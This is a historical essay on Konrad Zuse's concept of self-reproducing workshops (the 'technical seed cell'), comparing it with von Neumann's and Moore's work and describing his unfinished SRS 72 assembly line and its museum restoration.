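# Konrad Zuse on self-reproducing machines: the technical seed cell and the SRS 72 assembly line

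## Zuse, von Neumann and the idea of a machine that builds itself

A self-reproducing machine is a machine, or group of machines, that makes a working copy of itself from supplied materials or parts. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such a machine in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and most later writing on the subject starts from his work. The German engineer Konrad Zuse came to the idea through manufacturing, wanting to know which tools a small workshop would need to build another like itself. He used the term "technical seed cell" ("technische Keimzelle") for the simplest workshop from which a complete industrial plant could grow. In the early 1970s he began building an assembly line, the SRS 72, as a first step towards one.

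Zuse (1910–1995) studied civil engineering in Berlin and started building computers there in 1936 because he wanted calculating machines that suited engineers. In 1941 he demonstrated the Z3. Bruderer (2011), in *Konrad Zuse und die ETH Zürich*, calls it the first freely programmable computer in the world to calculate in binary floating point, which stores each number as binary digits and an exponent. During the war Zuse also did structural analysis for the aircraft maker Henschel. He re-established his company, Zuse KG, in 1949, and it delivered 251 computers in twenty years, according to Rojas (2023) in *Konrad Zuse's Early Computers*. The company lost its independence in 1964, two years before Zuse took up self-reproducing machines again.

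### What counts as self-reproduction

A self-reproducing machine may use material from its surroundings. John Kemeny, who wrote up von Neumann's lectures for *Scientific American* in 1955, pointed out that human beings cannot make something out of nothing either, and that a living thing makes another like itself out of the inert matter around it. It is harder to decide how much the surroundings may contribute. In 1980 a NASA study group imagined, in *Theoretical Background*, a robot that only has to plug a fuse into a second robot, which is otherwise complete. The second robot then starts working and can do the same for a third. This fits the definition but teaches nothing, since whoever supplies the nearly finished robots has already done the building. Von Neumann had given the same warning about choosing parts that are too large. He thought parts as small as atoms were no better, because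 the problem then becomes one of physics and chemistry.

Closure is the degree to which a system can make its own parts. A workshop with a foundry, a lathe and a milling machine has complete closure if the three together can make every part of another foundry, lathe and milling machine. If the workshop cannot make the lathe's electric motor, closure is incomplete, and somebody has to supply a motor for every new lathe. In a 1969 review, the computer scientist Michael Arbib called this the "fixed point problem of components" (Taylor and Dorin 2020, *More Recent Developments*).

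Heritable variation means changes in a machine's instructions that pass to its copies. Suppose the workshop builds from drawings and gives each new workshop a copy of them. A scratch on a gear isn't passed on, because new gears are made from the drawings, but an error in the drawings is copied to the next workshop and all its descendants. Most errors do harm, but a rare useful one spreads, so the line of machines can evolve. A machine can reproduce itself without heritable variation, but von Neumann wanted both. He proposed requiring inheritable mutations to exclude cases such as growing crystals, which also make more of themselves.

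### Von Neumann's construction

Von Neumann presented his scheme in lectures from 1948 onwards. The fullest account is his *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, published in 1966, nine years after his death. Arthur Burks edited and completed it from lecture transcripts and an unfinished manuscript. In the first version of the scheme, the machine floats in a large container among an unlimited supply of loose parts. There are about a dozen kinds of simple parts, including girders, muscle-like pieces that contract, organs that weld or cut, and switching elements that pass signals. The machine catches parts as they drift by, tests them to see what they are, and joins them together.

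In *From Idea to Reality*, Taylor and Dorin (2020) divide von Neumann's machine into a building unit, a copying unit and a control unit, which he labelled A, B and C. He added a tape, a chain of girders with or without side pieces, that encodes in binary the steps for building some machine X. He wrote the tape for X as φ(X).

The building unit A reads φ(X) and builds X, using up the tape as it goes. The copying unit B turns one tape into two identical tapes and pays no attention to what is on them. The control unit C switches the other two on in the right order. Together they form a universal constructor, a machine that builds any machine whose description it receives. Von Neumann then put the constructor's own description on the tape, so that X is A + B + C:

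1. At the start there is one machine with its tape: (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).
2. C switches on B, which makes two tapes out of the one.
3. C switches on A, which follows one of the tapes, consumes it, and builds a second A + B + C.
4. C attaches the remaining tape to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

The offspring now has everything the parent had at the start, but the parent has lost its tape and cannot reproduce again. Burks noticed this and explained in an editorial note that B should make three tapes instead of two, so that each machine finishes with one.

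The scheme answers an old objection that no finite machine could build a copy of itself. According to this objection, the machine would have to contain a description of itself. Because that description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, which would need its own description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's tape describes A, B and C but not itself. The offspring also needs a tape, which the copying unit makes by duplicating the marks without interpreting them. Because the machine uses the same tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as text to copy, there is no infinite regress. "This is not a vicious circle," von Neumann told his audience at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He had specified A and B before he mentioned any particular X, and he had specified C in terms that hold for every X, so he was free to choose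 an X that contained all three.

A machine could reproduce without a tape by inspecting itself and copying what it finds. Von Neumann considered this, and described a machine shop with a tool that would search any object, list its parts and connections, and build another. He judged it harder to design, because a machine's parts connect in all directions and it is difficult to keep track of which ones the tool has already listed, whereas a tape is a line and easy to copy. Inspection also faces a version of the regress, since an organ that inspects the machine cannot inspect itself. The NASA group thought there was a simple answer, which was to fit several such organs and have them share the job. In the 1970s Richard Laing, who later led that group, showed in a simple automaton model that reproduction by self-inspection can work, so the tape is one of several solutions, though a very efficient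 one.

A second objection troubled von Neumann more. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and it seems that any builder must contain a full description of its product and the rules for building it. Each generation should therefore be simpler than the last, but living things do not follow this pattern. Von Neumann conjectured that a machine needs some minimum number of parts to make machines as complex as itself or more so, and that machines with fewer parts can only make simpler ones. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions for parts as simple as his, but admitted he had no good estimate.

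To show how complexity could increase, von Neumann added a fourth unit, D, which can be any machine at all. If the tape describes A + B + C + D, the constructor makes a copy of itself and a D. A random error in the tape's description of A, B or C will probably make the next generation sterile. But an error in the description of D produces heritable variation, because the reproductive machinery stays intact and the offspring passes on both the altered unit, D′, and the altered tape.

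### The cellular model and what it left out

The floating machine was hard to treat with mathematical rigour. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a grid instead, and von Neumann worked on this cellular model from the autumn of 1952 until some time in 1953. The grid is an endless plane of square cells, each holding the same small automaton, which can be in any of 29 states. A cell's next state depends on its own present state and those of its four neighbours. One state is passive and serves as raw material. Sixteen states carry signals in the four directions, four more combine, delay or branch them, and the other eight occur only briefly while a cell is changing from passive to active.

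A machine on this board is a pattern of active cells. To reproduce, it extends an arm of signal-carrying cells into an empty region and converts the passive cells there, one by one, into the pattern described on its tape. When the new pattern is complete, the parent copies the tape into it, sends a starting signal and withdraws the arm. Kemeny estimated that a machine and its tape would take up about 200,000 cells. This is only a rough estimate, because von Neumann never finished the design, but it explains why no computer of the 1950s could run the machine. The first working implementation, with some simplifications, came in 1995.

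The model proves that self-reproduction involves no contradiction, but it gives very little help to anyone who wants to build a factory. Its cells need no fuel. Burks recorded that von Neumann meant to leave energy out of his first design and come back to it, perhaps by adding a battery to the list of parts. The model also leaves out repair. A machine on the board has no general way to find out what state an unknown cell is in, so it cannot inspect a damaged neighbour or itself, and it has to assume that the region it builds in is empty. Objects cannot move either, so the machine has to erase an object in one place and write it again in another.

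Closure is never a practical difficulty, because the raw material is freely available everywhere. The floating machine has the same advantage, since its girders and muscles come ready-made. Von Neumann told his Illinois audience that by taking the parts for granted he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. Zuse concentrated on the half that von Neumann left out.

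### When Zuse had the idea

The earliest evidence of Zuse's interest in self-reproducing machines is a file of shorthand diary notes from the autumn of 1941, the year of the Z3. The file is kept with his papers at the Deutsches Museum in Munich (Zuse 1941, *Stenografische Tagebuchnotizen ohne Titel*). The note of 25 October begins "Suppose there were a set of machine tools able to…", and the note of 16 November begins "Problem of the workshop". The file also contains an example of a computer-controlled machine tool. Taylor and Dorin cite the 1941 notebooks as confirmation that Zuse was already thinking along the lines of his later lecture.

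The term "seed cell" appears soon afterwards. *Stenografische Notizen ohne Titel* (Zuse, 1944) includes four handwritten sheets headed "Keimzellenproblem" (seed cell problem). Zuse did not date them, and the year is an archival estimate. He wrote them on a printed form of the Henschel aircraft works, which fits a wartime date, though he could have used the form after the war.

Zuse described the technical seed cell in a lecture on 28 May 1957, when the Technical University of Berlin gave him an honorary doctorate. He first discussed the idea in print after that. The university archive confirmed the date of the lecture for Taylor.

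Two catalogue entries give the wrong dates. *Assembly Line Self-Replicating Systems*, a page of the Konrad Zuse Internet Archive, dates Zuse's idea of self-replicating systems to 1957, but that is the year of the lecture, and the notebooks are sixteen years older. (Taylor and Dorin make a milder version of this mistake in their later chapter, where they have Zuse starting in the 1950s.) The bibliography dblp lists the printed lecture, *Gedanken zur Automation und zum Problem der technischen Keimzelle*, under 1956, but an extract from a lecture given in May 1957 cannot have come out then. It appeared in the first volume of the journal *Unternehmensforschung*, which presumably carries the year in which the volume began. The error matters a little because it would place Zuse level with the American mathematician Edward Moore, who published a proposal for self-reproducing factories in *Scientific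 American* in 1956.

Zuse came back to the subject after almost a decade. He wrote a typescript dated 31 August 1966 and a longer one dated 2 November, *Über sich selbst reproduzierende Systeme* ("On self-reproducing systems") (Zuse 1966), which runs to 28 sheets with illustrations. An article with the same title followed in the journal *Elektronische Rechenanlagen* (Zuse 1967). It led to the SRS 72, which he abandoned in 1974. On 12 May 1981 he gave a talk in English at an IBM luncheon, *On self-reproducing systems* (Zuse 1981). A second copy of its typescript survives with fourteen slides.

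### How much Zuse owed to von Neumann

The dates make it almost certain that Zuse did not get the idea from von Neumann. Von Neumann described his self-reproducing automaton to a small group of friends at Princeton in June 1948 and to a wider scientific audience that September, in a paper published in 1951. Zuse's first notes are almost seven years older than the Princeton talks. His "Keimzellenproblem" sheets also predate the talks, even if the archivists have misdated them by a year or two. Zuse was also used to working alone. In a short first-person account, *Konrad Zuse*, he recalled that he had not heard of Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English designer of mechanical computers, when he began work on his own computers.

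By the time of the 1957 lecture, Zuse could have read about von Neumann in Kemeny's article of 1955 or Moore's of 1956. The abstract printed with the lecture introduces workshops that can rebuild themselves as a problem "already discussed in some other connection". Zuse therefore did not present the problem as new, but he did not say who had discussed it. The German wording, "auch an anderer Stelle", means little more than "elsewhere too", and could refer to von Neumann, Moore or earlier remarks of Zuse's own.

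The lecture's omissions are better evidence that Zuse had the idea independently. The most striking thing in von Neumann's work is the tape and its double use, and a reader who had taken the idea from him or from Kemeny would hardly have left it out. But Taylor and Dorin observe that Zuse said nothing in 1957 about the information and control that his workshops would need. In his autobiography, *The Computer*, he called the practical problems "the actual bottlenecks that must be conquered". The book's arrangement also fits an early origin, since the passage on automation and self-reproducing systems is in the chapter on the end of the war and its aftermath, directly before the chapter on the founding of Zuse KG.

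Von Neumann's influence on Zuse becomes much more likely from 1966. Von Neumann's book came out that year, and Zuse returned to the subject under a new name, "self-reproducing systems", which is close to von Neumann's title. This may be coincidence, since the term was in general use by then. In *Rechnender Raum* ("Calculating Space", 1969), Zuse used cellular automata, which go back to von Neumann and Ulam, to describe the physical universe. If he borrowed anything substantial, it was probably there. His approach to the factory remained his own. In 1967 he was content to leave control of the process outside the self-reproducing system, to be provided by its surroundings, which Taylor and Dorin describe as in many ways the opposite of von Neumann's approach.

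## The technical seed cell and the surroundings it needs

Zuse's 1957 lecture began with ordinary automation. Factories then automated mainly the production of mass goods, because an expensive set-up pays for itself over thousands of identical pieces. Zuse wanted machines to design and manufacture one-off products as well, and he thought preparing this work mathematically would be especially important.

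Zuse had already automated one job in which the pieces differed. The wings and tailplanes of Henschel's remote-controlled bombs were made rather imprecisely, so workers measured them with gauges at about 80 points and then calculated adjustments. Zuse recalled in *Konrad Zuse* that he built a relay computer for the calculation and later a second machine that read the gauges automatically.

Machine tools flexible enough for one-off products might also be able to make machine tools. In the lecture, Zuse next described a workshop with complete closure, whose machines can together rebuild every machine in it, so no single machine has to reproduce itself. *From Idea to Reality* traces this idea back to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which groups of different machines reproduce collectively.

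Such a workshop could also make other things, which led Zuse to the question that interested him most: what is the simplest starting workshop, or technical seed cell, from which a complete industrial plant can "crystallize"? The seed cell can be much smaller than the plant, and may even lack machines the plant needs. For example, it doesn't need a milling machine if a foundry and a lathe are enough to build a crude one.

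Zuse compared these workshops with the axiom systems of mathematics. An axiom system is a short list of statements from which mathematicians derive all the theorems of a field, and they prefer to leave out any axiom that follows from the others. An engineer looking for a seed cell would likewise strike out every machine that the remaining ones can build. (Axioms don't wear out, though. A lathe does, so the workshop also needs a way to replace the machines it started with.)

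Mathematicians can choose different axioms for the same geometry, and similarly, the same plant could probably grow from several different seed cells. Which of them is "simplest" depends on whether one compares the number of machines, the number of kinds of part or the total mass.

### Shrinking the workshop and growing it back

Zuse then imagined a seed cell that builds a slightly smaller copy of itself. That copy builds a still smaller one, and so on until the workshop is microscopic. He called the last copy the "real" seed cell ("die echte Keimzelle") because it would be the smallest in size as well as the simplest in construction and logic.

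On paper, a workshop could shrink a millionfold, from 1 metre to 1 micrometre (roughly the length of a bacterium), in relatively few generations. The figures here are illustrative and do not come from Zuse. If each copy is half as long as its parent, this takes about 20 generations, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If each copy is only 10% shorter, which is closer to Zuse's "slightly", it takes about 131, since 0.9¹³¹ is roughly one millionth.

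To get a factory, engineers would run the sequence backwards, with each workshop building a larger one. Zuse speculated that future engineers might plant factories instead of building them, and would then only have to supply raw materials and energy. This stage takes far more material, because a workshop that is a million times longer, wider and taller has 10¹⁸ times the mass. The seed therefore has to double its mass about 60 times, which takes two months at one doubling a day and five years at one a month.

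The American writer Philip K. Dick had published a similar image two years earlier, at the end of his story "Autofac", where a factory launches miniature seeds of factories into space. Zuse could not have borrowed the self-rebuilding workshop from Dick, since it was already in his notebooks of 1941, but he might have borrowed the microscopic seed.

 Either way, the shrinking is the weakest step in the lecture.

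Physical forces affect a machine differently as it shrinks. A lathe half as long has a quarter of the surface and an eighth of the weight. After 20 halvings, it has a million times as much surface relative to its weight, so its parts stick together through forces that are negligible at full size. Accuracy is also a problem, because a lathe that works to a hundredth of a millimetre would, at a millionth of the size, have to work to a hundredth of a nanometre, which is less than the width of an atom. Long before that point, some other method, probably a chemical one, has to replace metal cutting.

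Zuse acknowledged that different physical principles and manufacturing methods apply at different scales, and he left this significant problem to future research. The problem is harder than his description suggests. Wherever the method changes, the next workshop can't be a smaller copy of the last one, so somebody has to invent a new kind. The microscopic seed would also need plans for every kind of workshop required to build back up to full size. Living cells prove that something a micrometre long can reproduce, but not that anyone can make such a thing by building successively smaller machine shops.

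At the end of the lecture, a short speech at a degree ceremony, Zuse asked his audience to forgive him for letting his imagination go further than was usual at scientific conferences. He later reprinted an extract as an appendix to his autobiography.

Readers differ on how central the microscopic seed was. In the Technical University of Munich's 2018 profile *I Have Learnt to Ask the Right Questions*, Nora Eibisch, the conservator who restored the SRS 72, says Zuse's "main idea" was microscopic technical systems that act like biological cells. In the lecture, however, the question about the simplest workshop comes first and makes sense at any size, so an engineer could work on it with only full-size machines.

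### The frame

Zuse's first typescript of 1966, *Supertechnik. Über sich selbst reproduzierende Systeme*, had a grander title than the 1967 article that grew out of it. In the article, he took encouragement from the biological cell to continue a project that seemed absurd given the technology of the day.

Zuse's main new concept was the frame ("Rahmen"), which he defined as "the environment in which the systems are viable". It includes all the outside facilities that supply a system's inputs and handle its outputs. The inputs may be raw materials, energy, information, tools and prefabricated parts. According to Zuse, the more complex the frame a system needs, the less autonomous the system is.

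This was a considerable retreat from Zuse's 1957 idea of a planted factory that needed only raw materials and energy. The summary in *Assembly Line Self-Replicating Systems* still describes the earlier version, a universal factory with those two inputs. The retreat made the project more practical, because an engineer can start with a system that does very little for itself and relies on the frame for the rest, then move tasks from the frame into the system one at a time.

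In 1958, the American chemist Homer Jacobson suggested rating models of self-reproduction by an "elegance factor", which rises as the environment gets simpler and contains less built-in instrumentation and simpler parts. Zuse's degree of autonomy applies much the same idea to factories. Neither has a unit of measurement, so both work best for comparing two versions of the same system.

To make systems more autonomous, Zuse advised radically simplifying and standardising their parts. A workshop needs tools for each kind of part it makes for itself, and those tools consist of parts that need tools in turn. If every machine uses the same few beams, bolts and gears, the workshop has fewer kinds of parts to make and its surroundings have less to supply. Standard parts are seldom the best ones for a particular job, however, so the machines will probably be heavier and slower than purpose-built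 ones.

*More Recent Developments* draws a parallel with a 2017 proposal by Will Langford and colleagues, who reduced a self-reproducing machine to thirteen basic kinds of part in four groups: structural, flexible, electronic and moving. Such a short list makes assembly much easier, but someone or something still has to manufacture the parts.

Zuse had passed over information and control in 1957. He later suggested putting both in the frame too, outside the self-reproducing system.

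### Does it reproduce itself?

A crystal in a salt solution makes more crystal, and its frame, the surroundings it needs, is very simple. If a simple frame were enough to make something autonomous, a crystal would be more autonomous than any workshop, which can't be what Zuse wanted. Von Neumann excluded crystals because they lack heritable variation. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist who built self-reproducing chains of wooden blocks in the late 1950s, required self-reproducing structures to have definite boundaries, which crystals lack.

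Another reason is that, for Zuse's purpose, a seed cell has to turn into a factory. A crystal reproduces itself in a weak sense, but it can only make more crystal. The frame is therefore a poor definition of self-reproduction, but it is useful for comparing systems that can make roughly the same range of things.

A workshop that makes all its parts except its electric motors is a more realistic case. In Zuse's terms, it reproduces itself in a frame that contains a motor factory. Denying that it reproduces itself seems pedantic, since we say that humans reproduce even though they can't make vitamin C and have to get it from food.

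The frame can grow until it supplies almost everything that reproduction needs. Jacobson built a model railway on which two coupled cars, waiting on a siding, picked out two more cars from the passing traffic and switched them onto the next siding to form a second pair. But the cars arrived complete, with their instructions already on board, and Jacobson himself called the environment "extremely arbitrary". The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby went further and gave the yawn as an example, since a yawn reproduces well in a suitable environment of people. There is no obvious point between a machine with a bought-in motor and a yawn at which self-reproduction stops. Zuse's frame doesn't set one, but it requires an engineer to list everything that comes from outside.

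The third case, Zuse's own, is a workshop that makes all its parts but runs on instructions from an outside computer, which it does not copy. Zuse conceded that this raises the question of how far the system can still be called self-reproducing. He left that question open, but suspected that this design would be the most useful in practice.

There is a good case for his choice. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described an electronic circuit that could imitate the behaviour of a second circuit, and Taylor and Dorin object that the imitated circuit plays no active part in its own reproduction. Zuse's workshop does, because its own machines cut and assemble the new ones. Instructions can also be reused, so every workshop can follow the same drawings, although each needs its own motors. And a workshop that built its own computer would have had to make transistors, which are much harder to manufacture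 than gears.

### What incomplete closure costs

Finished parts are a heavier burden than drawings because the need for them grows with the number of workshops. Suppose a workshop can make 95% of the mass of its copy and has to import the other 5%. After ten doublings, one workshop has become 1,024, of which 1,023 are new. The parts imported for the new ones weigh as much as 1,023 × 0.05, or about 51, complete workshops.

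Even so, the outside world has supplied parts with the mass of only 51 workshops and received 1,023 workshops in return. But half of those imports, about 26 workshop masses, fall in the last doubling, and the next doubling would need 51 more. The supplier's output has to grow as fast as the number of workshops. If it can deliver only five workshop masses per generation, it can support no more than 100 new workshops per generation, and growth becomes linear once that limit is reached.

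Mass can also be a misleading measure, because the missing 5% is likely to be the parts that are hardest to make, such as motors, bearings and electronics. Alex Ellery, who works on self-reproducing machines made only from materials found on the Moon, regards the 3D printing of motors as a key hurdle. In 2013, Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed starting on the Moon with machines that can't fully reproduce and that people operate from Earth, then working towards self-sufficiency in stages. Their plan combines incomplete closure with outside control, as Zuse's did in 1967.

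In 1957 the workshop was meant to rebuild every machine in it, but Zuse seems to have accepted incomplete closure in the end. In a 1987 talk at Lund, included in *Konrad Zuse*, he described a tool factory that can reproduce "its own essential component parts".

### Von Neumann's priorities and Moore's

In the same talk Zuse said that von Neumann had treated the subject as pure mathematics, while Zuse himself, as an engineer, cared more about the conditions for actual construction. This is a little unfair to von Neumann, who knew that surroundings matter. He thought it meaningless to call an automaton good or bad "without telling in what milieu it operates", and he planned a series of increasingly lifelike models, starting with the cellular model.

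Zuse's contrast does, though, accurately describe what each man achieved. Von Neumann set manufacture aside, so he could decide what his parts were and how they behaved, and this let him prove something about the logic. Zuse worked on manufacture instead and could not give a comparable proof, because whether a set of machine tools can make all its own parts depends on metals, tolerances and wear, and the only convincing way to find out is to try.

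In his 1956 article, Edward Moore took the logic of self-reproduction from von Neumann and proposed an "artificial living plant" that would extract raw materials from air, water and soil, refine them with energy from sunlight, make its own parts and assemble a duplicate. People would harvest the plants for valuable materials. He expected to start on seashores, where materials and sunlight are easy to reach, and perhaps to move on to the ocean surface, deserts and Antarctica.

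| System | Raw materials | Energy | Finished parts | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's floating machine | not needed | left out of the model | all from outside | on the machine's own tape |
| Zuse's system of 1967 | from the frame | from the frame | as few kinds as possible from the frame | from the frame |
| Moore's artificial plant | extracted by the machine | sunlight | none from outside | inside the machine, following von Neumann |

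Moore was more specific than Zuse about the economics. He put the cost at $50–70 million over five to ten years if all went well, and at hundreds of millions over several decades if it didn't. To be a better investment than a bank deposit, the plants would have to double in number faster than money doubles at compound interest, which takes about 14 years at 5%.

He also argued from physics that the machines should be small. The energy needed to build a copy rises with the machine's mass, but the sunlight it can collect rises only with its surface area, so he wanted plants that were "small, or at least very thin". Zuse wanted small seed cells too, but his were to run on energy supplied by engineers, so this argument did not apply to them.

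Moore expected chemical engineering to be the greatest difficulty, and he could not postpone it, because the machine he designed would sit on a beach and have to refine its own metal before it could make its first part. Zuse could leave refining, part-making and control to the surrounding frame and begin with assembly alone.

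## The SRS 72 assembly line

Zuse started with a machine that only put in screws. He built it in 1969 and 1970 with money from the West German research ministry. Nora Eibisch, who later restored the SRS 72, describes it in Kultur & Technik (2012), the magazine of the Deutsches Museum. The machine moves along three axes and turns about the vertical one. A spindle takes a slotted screw from a magazine, carries it to two workpieces and screws them together. One workpiece is already threaded, so the machine doesn't need a nut or a second tool to hold one. Zuse's son Horst and an employee of Zuse KG designed and implemented the program control.

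Screws were a sensible place to start, because a device that sets screws can do much of the work of assembling a machine held together mostly by screws. Assembly also requires fetching the parts and holding them in position, which Zuse designed the SRS 72 to do.

### Studies, reviewers and money

Zuse's feasibility study, *Studie über die Durchführbarkeit der Forschungsaufgabe* (1970), is dated 19 December. It runs to 31 sheets, and its notes refer to 28 drawings. The Deutsches Museum's file *Gutachten zum Projekt Zuses* (1971) contains two expert opinions on the plan. One, dated 16 September, concerns "Forschungsvorhaben NT 148 II" (research project NT 148 II). The other, dated 4 October, came from the Technical University of Berlin, which had given Zuse his honorary doctorate fourteen years earlier. On 30 June 1972 he completed a seven-sheet final report, *Montagestraße im Rahmen sich selbst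 reproduzierender Systeme* (1972).

The study, reviews and final report suggest that the project had a sponsor, but Eibisch writes that Zuse paid for the line himself. Zuse also approached industry for money, but if he paid for everything, no company contributed. Perhaps the ministry paid for design work up to June 1972 and Zuse paid for the construction. The "II" in the project number would then mark a second stage, after the screw-setting device, but this is a guess from a file number. The catalogue entry doesn't record the reviewers' verdicts, so they may also have advised against the project, though it would then be odd for Zuse to write a final report.

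Most of the machine probably didn't exist yet at the time of that report, which would explain why work continued. On 28 September 1974 Zuse signed a description of the line, *Montagestrasse. Beschreibung des 1973/74 gebauten Modells* (1974), whose title dates the model's construction to 1973/74. In the meantime he had drawn *Teil der Montagestraße* (1972), a sheet dated 10 September 1972 that may show part of a gripper, and *Steuerung der Montagestraße* (1973), another circuit diagram for the control. A photograph in Kultur & Technik shows carriages holding two workpieces, and its caption gives the date as "around 1972". Either Zuse had some of the hardware before 1973 or the caption is a year or two out.

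The project ended soon after the 1974 description. Taylor and Dorin say Zuse abandoned it in 1974, while Eibisch says he gave up further development after 1974. Both say the reasons are unknown. Cost may have been one, since Zuse was 64 and paying for the work himself. Difficulty with the control may have been another, because it was the least finished part of the machine.

### How the line would have joined two parts

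The SRS 72 is three metres long and about one metre wide, and stands a metre and a half high on its table. Four rails run along it. They form an outer track on each side and an assembly channel down the middle. Five units travel along the rails on ball bearings:

- Two assembly carriages, built as mirror images of each other, share one outer track and fetch the parts.
- Two stage carriages, also mirror images, run above the central channel and hold a part in place.
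- A screw-setting device runs on the other outer track.

The rails also carry a store for workpieces and two stores for interchangeable grippers. Zuse presumably wanted the carriages to change grippers to suit the shape of the part. The line consists of standard parts with a base dimension of four millimetres. If the holes in every part are a multiple of four millimetres apart, parts from different assemblies will fit one another, and a program can give positions in whole steps.

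Eibisch reconstructs one assembly operation as follows:

1. Both assembly carriages drive to the store at the same time and pick up a workpiece with threaded holes.
2. They hand it over to the stage carriages, which hold it above the channel.
3. The assembly carriages go back to the store for a second workpiece, which has plain holes drilled right through it.
4. They bring the second workpiece up to the first, so that the plain holes lie over the threaded ones.
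5. The screw-setting device takes a screw from one of three magazines, each for a different length of screw, and drives it through the plain hole into the thread.
6. The joined piece goes to a storage place.

The carriages work in pairs, probably to grip long parts at both ends. This makes coordination harder, because if one carriage lags by a millimetre, the part twists and the holes no longer line up. The whole line has 26 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, compared with six for a typical industrial robot arm. If the screw-setting device kept the four it had as a separate machine, the carriages and their grippers account for the other 22.

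Zuse planned to run the assembly line with the control system of the Graphomat, an automatic drawing machine from Zuse KG. The choice makes sense up to a point, since a drawing machine also moves a tool to programmed coordinates, but it only has to move a pen across a flat sheet. The wiring plan *Steuerung der Montagestraße*, from March 1972, shows a strip reader and the circuits for driving the units' motors. Zuse was still adding to it on 24 June, six days before the date of the final report.

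The strip resembles von Neumann's tape, but the SRS 72 had no unit for copying the strip. The instructions were to come from the frame, as Zuse had proposed in 1967.

The line was meant to assemble another SRS 72. Zuse would build the first one by hand and then feed it finished parts identical to its own. The second line would assemble a third, and so on. It is hard to see how the machine he built could have assembled more than sections of a copy. A second line three metres long and a metre wide would not fit between the rails of the first, so somebody would have to lift out the finished sections and join them by hand. The copy's motors would also need wiring, and the only joining tool on the SRS 72 is a screwdriver.

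### Whether it ever ran

*More Recent Developments* reports, citing Eibisch's 2012 article, that the machine was apparently not completed to a working state. Eibisch is slightly more cautious and says only that neither Zuse's papers nor the people who knew him give any indication that the line was ever in operation.

Two pieces of physical evidence point the other way, but only weakly. Some of the components show marks of abrasion, but carriages also rub against their rails when pushed by hand, which any builder would do while fitting them. One picture of the line includes a power connection, which suggests that Zuse meant to run the motors, and perhaps that he tried one or two.

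The missing program is much stronger evidence. Eibisch states that there is no program for controlling the individual units and no exact description of how they were to work together. Zuse's 1974 description evidently did not fill that gap. Without a program, an operator could still have switched on one motor at a time, but the line could not have carried out the six steps above by itself. A program may have existed and been lost, but Zuse's papers include even drawings he had discarded, so one would expect some trace of it.

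Under the European standard that Eibisch cites, an assembly robot consists of a manipulator and a control. Zuse built the manipulator and gave it connections for a control. There is no record that it ever joined two parts automatically, and it did not reproduce itself. The screw-setting device of 1969–70 did have a program control.

### From assembling parts to making them

Even a perfect SRS 72 would have had no closure at all, since it could not make a single one of its own parts. Zuse knew this and planned to add the missing abilities in later systems. An overview drawing, probably from 1969, shows the development of "workshops under the microscope" ("Werkstätten unter dem Mikroskop"), with the starting system in "Rahmen I" (frame I). Eibisch describes the sequence, which comes down to four stages:

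| Stage | Supplied from outside | Done inside the system |
|---|---|---|
| Starting line | finished parts | assembly |
| Early successors | finished parts, special parts and tools | assembly, plus drilling, turning and cutting some parts |
| Later successors | simpler semi-finished parts | also making tools, control equipment and measuring devices |
| Last stage | raw material | everything, perhaps including energy supply and passing on the instructions |

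Machining, the second stage, demands much more of the machine than assembly, the first. A carriage that holds a part while a screw goes in has to resist only a small force. Cutting with a lathe or a drill produces much larger forces, so the machine has to be stiffer and heavier, and it also has to clear away metal chips. As the cutting edges wear down, the parts gradually drift out of tolerance unless something measures them. In Zuse's plan, the system makes its own measuring devices only after machining has begun, so until then they would have to come from outside.

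There is also a logical gap, because an exact copy of an assembly line is always another assembly line. For a successor to have a lathe, someone has to design a lathe out of standard parts, supply any parts the line can't make and write the program for assembling it. Zuse's later systems are therefore new designs, each built with the help of the one before. Von Neumann's universal constructor also had to be given the descriptions it followed. For the SRS 72, an engineer would have had to write them, at least for the first few generations.

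The plan was still reasonable. Machine tools developed in roughly this way, with people using crude lathes to build better ones. Each stage would also have been useful by itself, because a factory can use a flexible assembly machine even if the machine never reproduces. But the SRS 72 tested only the first stage, and achieving closure becomes hard only at the second.

Zuse still wanted the later systems to shrink to microscopic seed cells, as he had in his 1957 lecture. Eibisch points out that the American physicist Richard Feynman put forward similar ideas in 1959, in a talk that became famous in nanotechnology. Feynman wanted "a billion tiny factories, models of each other" that would all drill and stamp at once. Eibisch concludes that the two men worked independently, and that hardly anyone has noticed that Zuse came first.

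In 1973, while redrawing the circuits of the SRS 72, Zuse wrote a manuscript called *Information und Evolution*, which he never published. It proposes releasing seed cells on other planets, where they would take in raw materials, reproduce and develop into complex plants.

### Rebuilding the line from loose parts

The SRS 72 came to the Deutsches Museum in 2006 with Zuse's papers, and the screw-setting device followed in 2010. That year Eibisch, then a doctoral student at the Technical University of Munich, had to work out which of a large number of separate parts belonged together. According to the TUM profile, she worked from Zuse's sketches. She also says there that wear is important evidence for a conservator because it shows which wheels turned more than others and which levers people pulled most often.

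The Konrad Zuse Internet Archive's *Technical Drawings* collection for the assembly line has 493 items, but not all of them show the machine that Zuse eventually built. A component drawing of 3 January 1972, *Bauteil der Montagestraße* (1972), has "SRS 72 Überholt" (superseded) written on the back. Photographs help to establish which drawings match the built machine. The Deutsches Museum's *Zuse-Montagestrasse-Modell* (1974) record describes a photograph from about 1974 that shows the screw magazine, the screwing head and an assembly carriage together.

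If two parts of the rebuilt line fit together in only one way, that is good evidence of how Zuse joined them. The line also shows how far each carriage can travel and whether the screw spindle can reach the workpiece. It can't show what order Zuse wanted the motors to run in, or how fast, because that information belonged in a program that doesn't exist. It also can't show how complete the machine was in 1974. Where Eibisch used a drawing to position a part, the match between the two isn't independent evidence that the position is correct.

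The line was not running when she wrote her 2012 article, although the TUM profile credits her with fitting the parts together into a "functioning ensemble". She judged that putting it into operation would take great effort and would be possible only by speculation. Instead, she drew the whole machine with computer-aided design software so that an animation could show museum visitors how it might have worked.

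This was the right decision. If she had written a program to make the line screw two plates together, visitors would have seen a machine of the 2010s with parts from the 1970s. An animation carries some of the same risk, since a smooth film of a working machine is more persuasive than a drawing, but it doesn't alter the original. Students in Munich also worked with Eibisch and the museum on *The Technological Germ Cell (TGC) by Konrad Zuse*, a 3D model of the seed cell, for which no original machine exists.

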